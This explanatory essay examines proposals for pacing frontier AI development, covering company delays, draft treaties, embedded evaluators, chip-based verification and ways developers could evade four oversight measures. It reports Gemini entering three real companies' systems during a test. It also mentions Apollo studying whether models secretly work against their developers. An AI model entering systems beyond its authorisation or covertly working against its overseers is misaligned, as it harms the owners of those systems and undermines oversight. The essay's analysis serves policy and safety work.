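Anthropic has started to follow parts of this list on its own. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and safety work is not ready. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no incident prompted the delay, and the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

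Anthropic had dropped its written promise to pause nine months earlier, yet it has now restrained itself more than it ever visibly did while the promise was in force. But six weeks is short, smaller experiments continue, and outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. That gap is a fair measure of how much more Anthropic would do if its rivals had to do the same.

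### OpenAI and the employees' letter

OpenAI has made two rather different proposals. One, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), is a plan for a federal statute with annual outside audits, incident reports and penalties. The government's testing institute, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. But it could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he wants states to remain free to go further. But in October a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic supported raised doubts about this, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise the draft.

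OpenAI made its second proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it contains two principles. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how much smarter than people an AI may become. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The June plan was specific and would be binding, but it gave nobody the power to stop a model. The November principles could be used to stop one, but OpenAI did not explain who would apply them or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

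For the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 4 means that the model predicts the next piece of text as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently. If two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 256, they predict it equally well, but their perplexities depend on how each company's software divides the sentence. A model that gets it in four pieces has a perplexity of 4, because 4⁴ is 256, while one that gets it in eight has a perplexity of 2, because 2⁸ is also 256. Developers could make the scores comparable by measuring per character on a shared text, which they would have to keep out of their training data. It would be harder to account for the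 abilities that models gain from later training, which perplexity may not reflect.

The companies' employees had asked for less, so more of them could agree. In a July 2026 letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people at frontier developers asked for American support for an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. People who thought a slowdown unnecessary in 2026 could still sign, because the letter was about having the option to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

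Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Altman argued in September that companies do not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before giving the public more assurance. He thought that only coordination between countries clearly required governments (Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

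### Why others object

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told CBS News that the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Huang does not deny that AI is risky, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat speed and safety as alternatives. At a conference in September, he put President Trump on speakerphone, and the two agreed that they would not let a slowdown happen. Infobae's *El jefe de Nvidia rechazó frenar la IA con Trump en altavoz* (2026) points out that other companies train on Nvidia's chips, so delaying training by a month would also delay chip purchases by a month. Nvidia did sign the White House accord, but the accord does not slow any company down.

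In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objected that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their models frighten them. They also have selfish reasons to, since they are liable for damage and customers dislike unpredictable models. Sacks is right that two companies with a large lead have room for some restraint, as both have since shown. OpenAI, too, paused training of its most capable models in September. But he also said that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it, and an agreement between the two leading rivals to hold back a product is what antitrust lawyers worry about most.

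In December Sacks called Amodei's five elements "regulatory capture", citing the fixed costs for small companies. The strength of this objection depends on where the thresholds are, since rules for a few frontier models would hardly affect a business that adapts a small one. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

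China's public response was hostile. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described the September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing would rather build its own global AI cooperation organisation, and its top diplomat has said it is speeding up that work. China's suspicion is understandable. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" and deny China advanced chips, and he considers a global pause unlikely. On those terms, China would share in the restraint and get nothing in return. China refused to join the Montreal Protocol on similar terms, and the members used funding to persuade it to join.

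### Agreements that researchers have drafted

Researchers have written more detailed proposals, which differ mainly in when the demanding duties begin.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes following the ozone treaties by starting with general aims, such as sharing AI's benefits and limiting its global risks. Countries that disagree about the danger could all join at that stage. But the ozone negotiators took two and a half years to get from the convention to the protocol, and that was fast. It is still longer than the horizon of Amodei's fear about the internet, which is one year at most.

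*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty whose strictest duty, to pause, would be agreed at the start but take effect only when ordered. A network of government AI institutes would audit any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger loses little by signing, because it expects that the pause will never be ordered. The treaty is weakest in its reliance on test results, since a government whose best developer was about to be stopped would dispute any result as ambiguous as those of Anthropic's tests for biological risk. The treaty would therefore need an arbiter whose verdict the parties accepted in advance, and it would be hard to get the United States and China to agree to that.

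*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a scheme that companies could have tried without a treaty. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and tell the others, who would also pause related work. All of them would resume once they had adequate precautions. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or law. Developers adopted the tests in their safety frameworks, and some promised to pause on their own. They never adopted the commitment to pause when another developer's model failed, which would have made pausing bearable for that developer.

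The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft agreement in November 2025 whose duties would apply immediately. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses large-scale risks. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft would also prohibit some research, because better methods could make it possible to build dangerous models with little computation. MIRI accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed a milder version in which the two countries pause for a couple of years while current models spread through the economy, according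 to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the only check in these proposals already in use. Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, desks and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, although Anthropic can remove some kinds of confidential information. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic staff may not show the evaluators user data, legal matters or details of how the models are built, and that the evaluators may not own shares in the company or take its money.

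OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

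Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that any of this can work without government backing. Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors work alongside the staff, but the law requires banks to accept them. An evaluator whom a developer admits voluntarily, and who earns a fifth of what its staff earn, will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Sacks, who disagrees with Karpf on most other points, also says METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

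The ban on shares and funding addresses part of this complaint, and the right to publish addresses more of it. Neither helps if Anthropic ends the arrangement, which no law prevents. Because METR is present at both companies, the same people can judge whether two rivals are keeping the same promise, an advantage that Karpf doesn't consider. But a careless evaluator could also carry secrets from one to the other, which is presumably one reason Anthropic withholds its designs. The larger problem is that the companies with the worst safety grades haven't invited anyone in.

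### Chips and data centres

Governments that distrust each other will not rely on a few visiting inspectors, so most research on checking an international agreement starts with hardware. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would keep 100,000 chips busy for 29 days. The chips and their cooling would draw about 150 megawatts. Satellites and electricity records would reveal such a site, but not whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

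To find out, inspectors need evidence from the chips. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights they are working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, which an inspector could use to check that the declared run produced those weights. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a company secretly uses 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, and each check is reliable, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used for it.

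This works only for chips that the inspector knows about, a limit that Syria exploited under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could track new chips from the start. Finding all the chips already sold, including smuggled ones, would be harder. MIRI's draft sets its limit as low as 16 chips because small clusters are the easiest to conceal. At the speeds above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

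*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six ways to check compliance that could back each other up. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Many of the devices had yet to be built or tested against someone trying to fool them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that pacing is a good idea, but they want the American government to speed up work on verification technology now, because an agreement will be impossible to verify if the technology isn't ready when governments want it.

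### Four measures and how a developer could break them

In the repeated game between two developers, whether a promise holds depends largely on how fast others notice a breach. Four measures proposed by companies and researchers differ greatly in how quickly a breach would be noticed. The times below are rough judgements.

| Measure | What counts as a breach | Who could notice | How soon | What a developer could hide |
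|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Missing the deadline for a reportable event | Victims, staff, embedded evaluators | Days to weeks if there is an outside victim, otherwise perhaps never | Events that stay inside the company |
| Outside testing before release | Releasing a model without the test | Anyone | The same day | Stronger models that it uses only internally |
| Cap on training computation | A run above the cap | Inspectors with access to chips and records | Weeks with monitoring, perhaps years without | Undeclared chips, or one run split among several sites |
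| Waiting period | Using a new model too early to build the next | Staff and evaluators who can see usage records | Days with the records, perhaps never without | Capability research under the name of safety work |

**Incident reporting** places little burden on developers, but the deadline usually runs from when the company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly will have few to report. The definition of a reportable incident matters as much. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test. It said the model stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real, and that this was not misalignment. If developers had to report only "misalignment", Google could have reported nothing. A duty to report every unauthorised entry into another party's system would leave less to interpretation, and the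 system's owner could sometimes catch a company that failed to report.

**Outside testing before release** would be the hardest of the four agreements to break unnoticed, because a company can't sell a model in secret. The difficulty is deciding which models need a test. OpenAI's June plan would exempt updates below some threshold. If the threshold were a score 10 percent higher than the previous release's, five updates of 9 percent each would raise the score by 54 percent without a new test, so the rule should compare each update with the last version that outsiders tested. A release test also misses models that never reach the public, and many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. Amodei's first element, which covers training and internal use, is partly a response to this problem.

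A **cap on training computation** is exact, and chips can provide evidence of whether developers comply. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods had been halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after 16 months, developers under a fixed cap could achieve what would have taken four times the computation at the start. A cap on only the largest model could also lead developers to shift chips to other models. When OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure systems in August, the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by 59 percent within a week, while the amount for other models rose by 17 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

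A **waiting period** targets the process that worries Amodei. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and building its successor would take 120 days without it. A developer that uses the new model at once finishes in 60 days. If it must wait 14 days, it works at the old speed until then and does the remaining 106 days' worth of work at double speed, finishing after 67 days. With a 75-day wait, it finishes after about 98 days.

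The rule has a larger effect as models improve. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the next one would take 12 days without a wait, 25 with the short wait and 80 with the long one. A developer that keeps the rule cannot use one generation to build the next in less time than the waiting period, however capable the models become, which is why Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

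It is also the easiest of the four to break unnoticed. People can disagree about whether a model is new or just an improved version of the old one, and about when its training ended. Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety research, which can look much like capabilities research. An evaluator with access to internal records could examine such cases within days, but a rival can see only the release dates. In the first example, a company that ignored the 75-day rule would finish its next model more than five weeks early, and its competitors could not tell whether it had cheated or worked faster.
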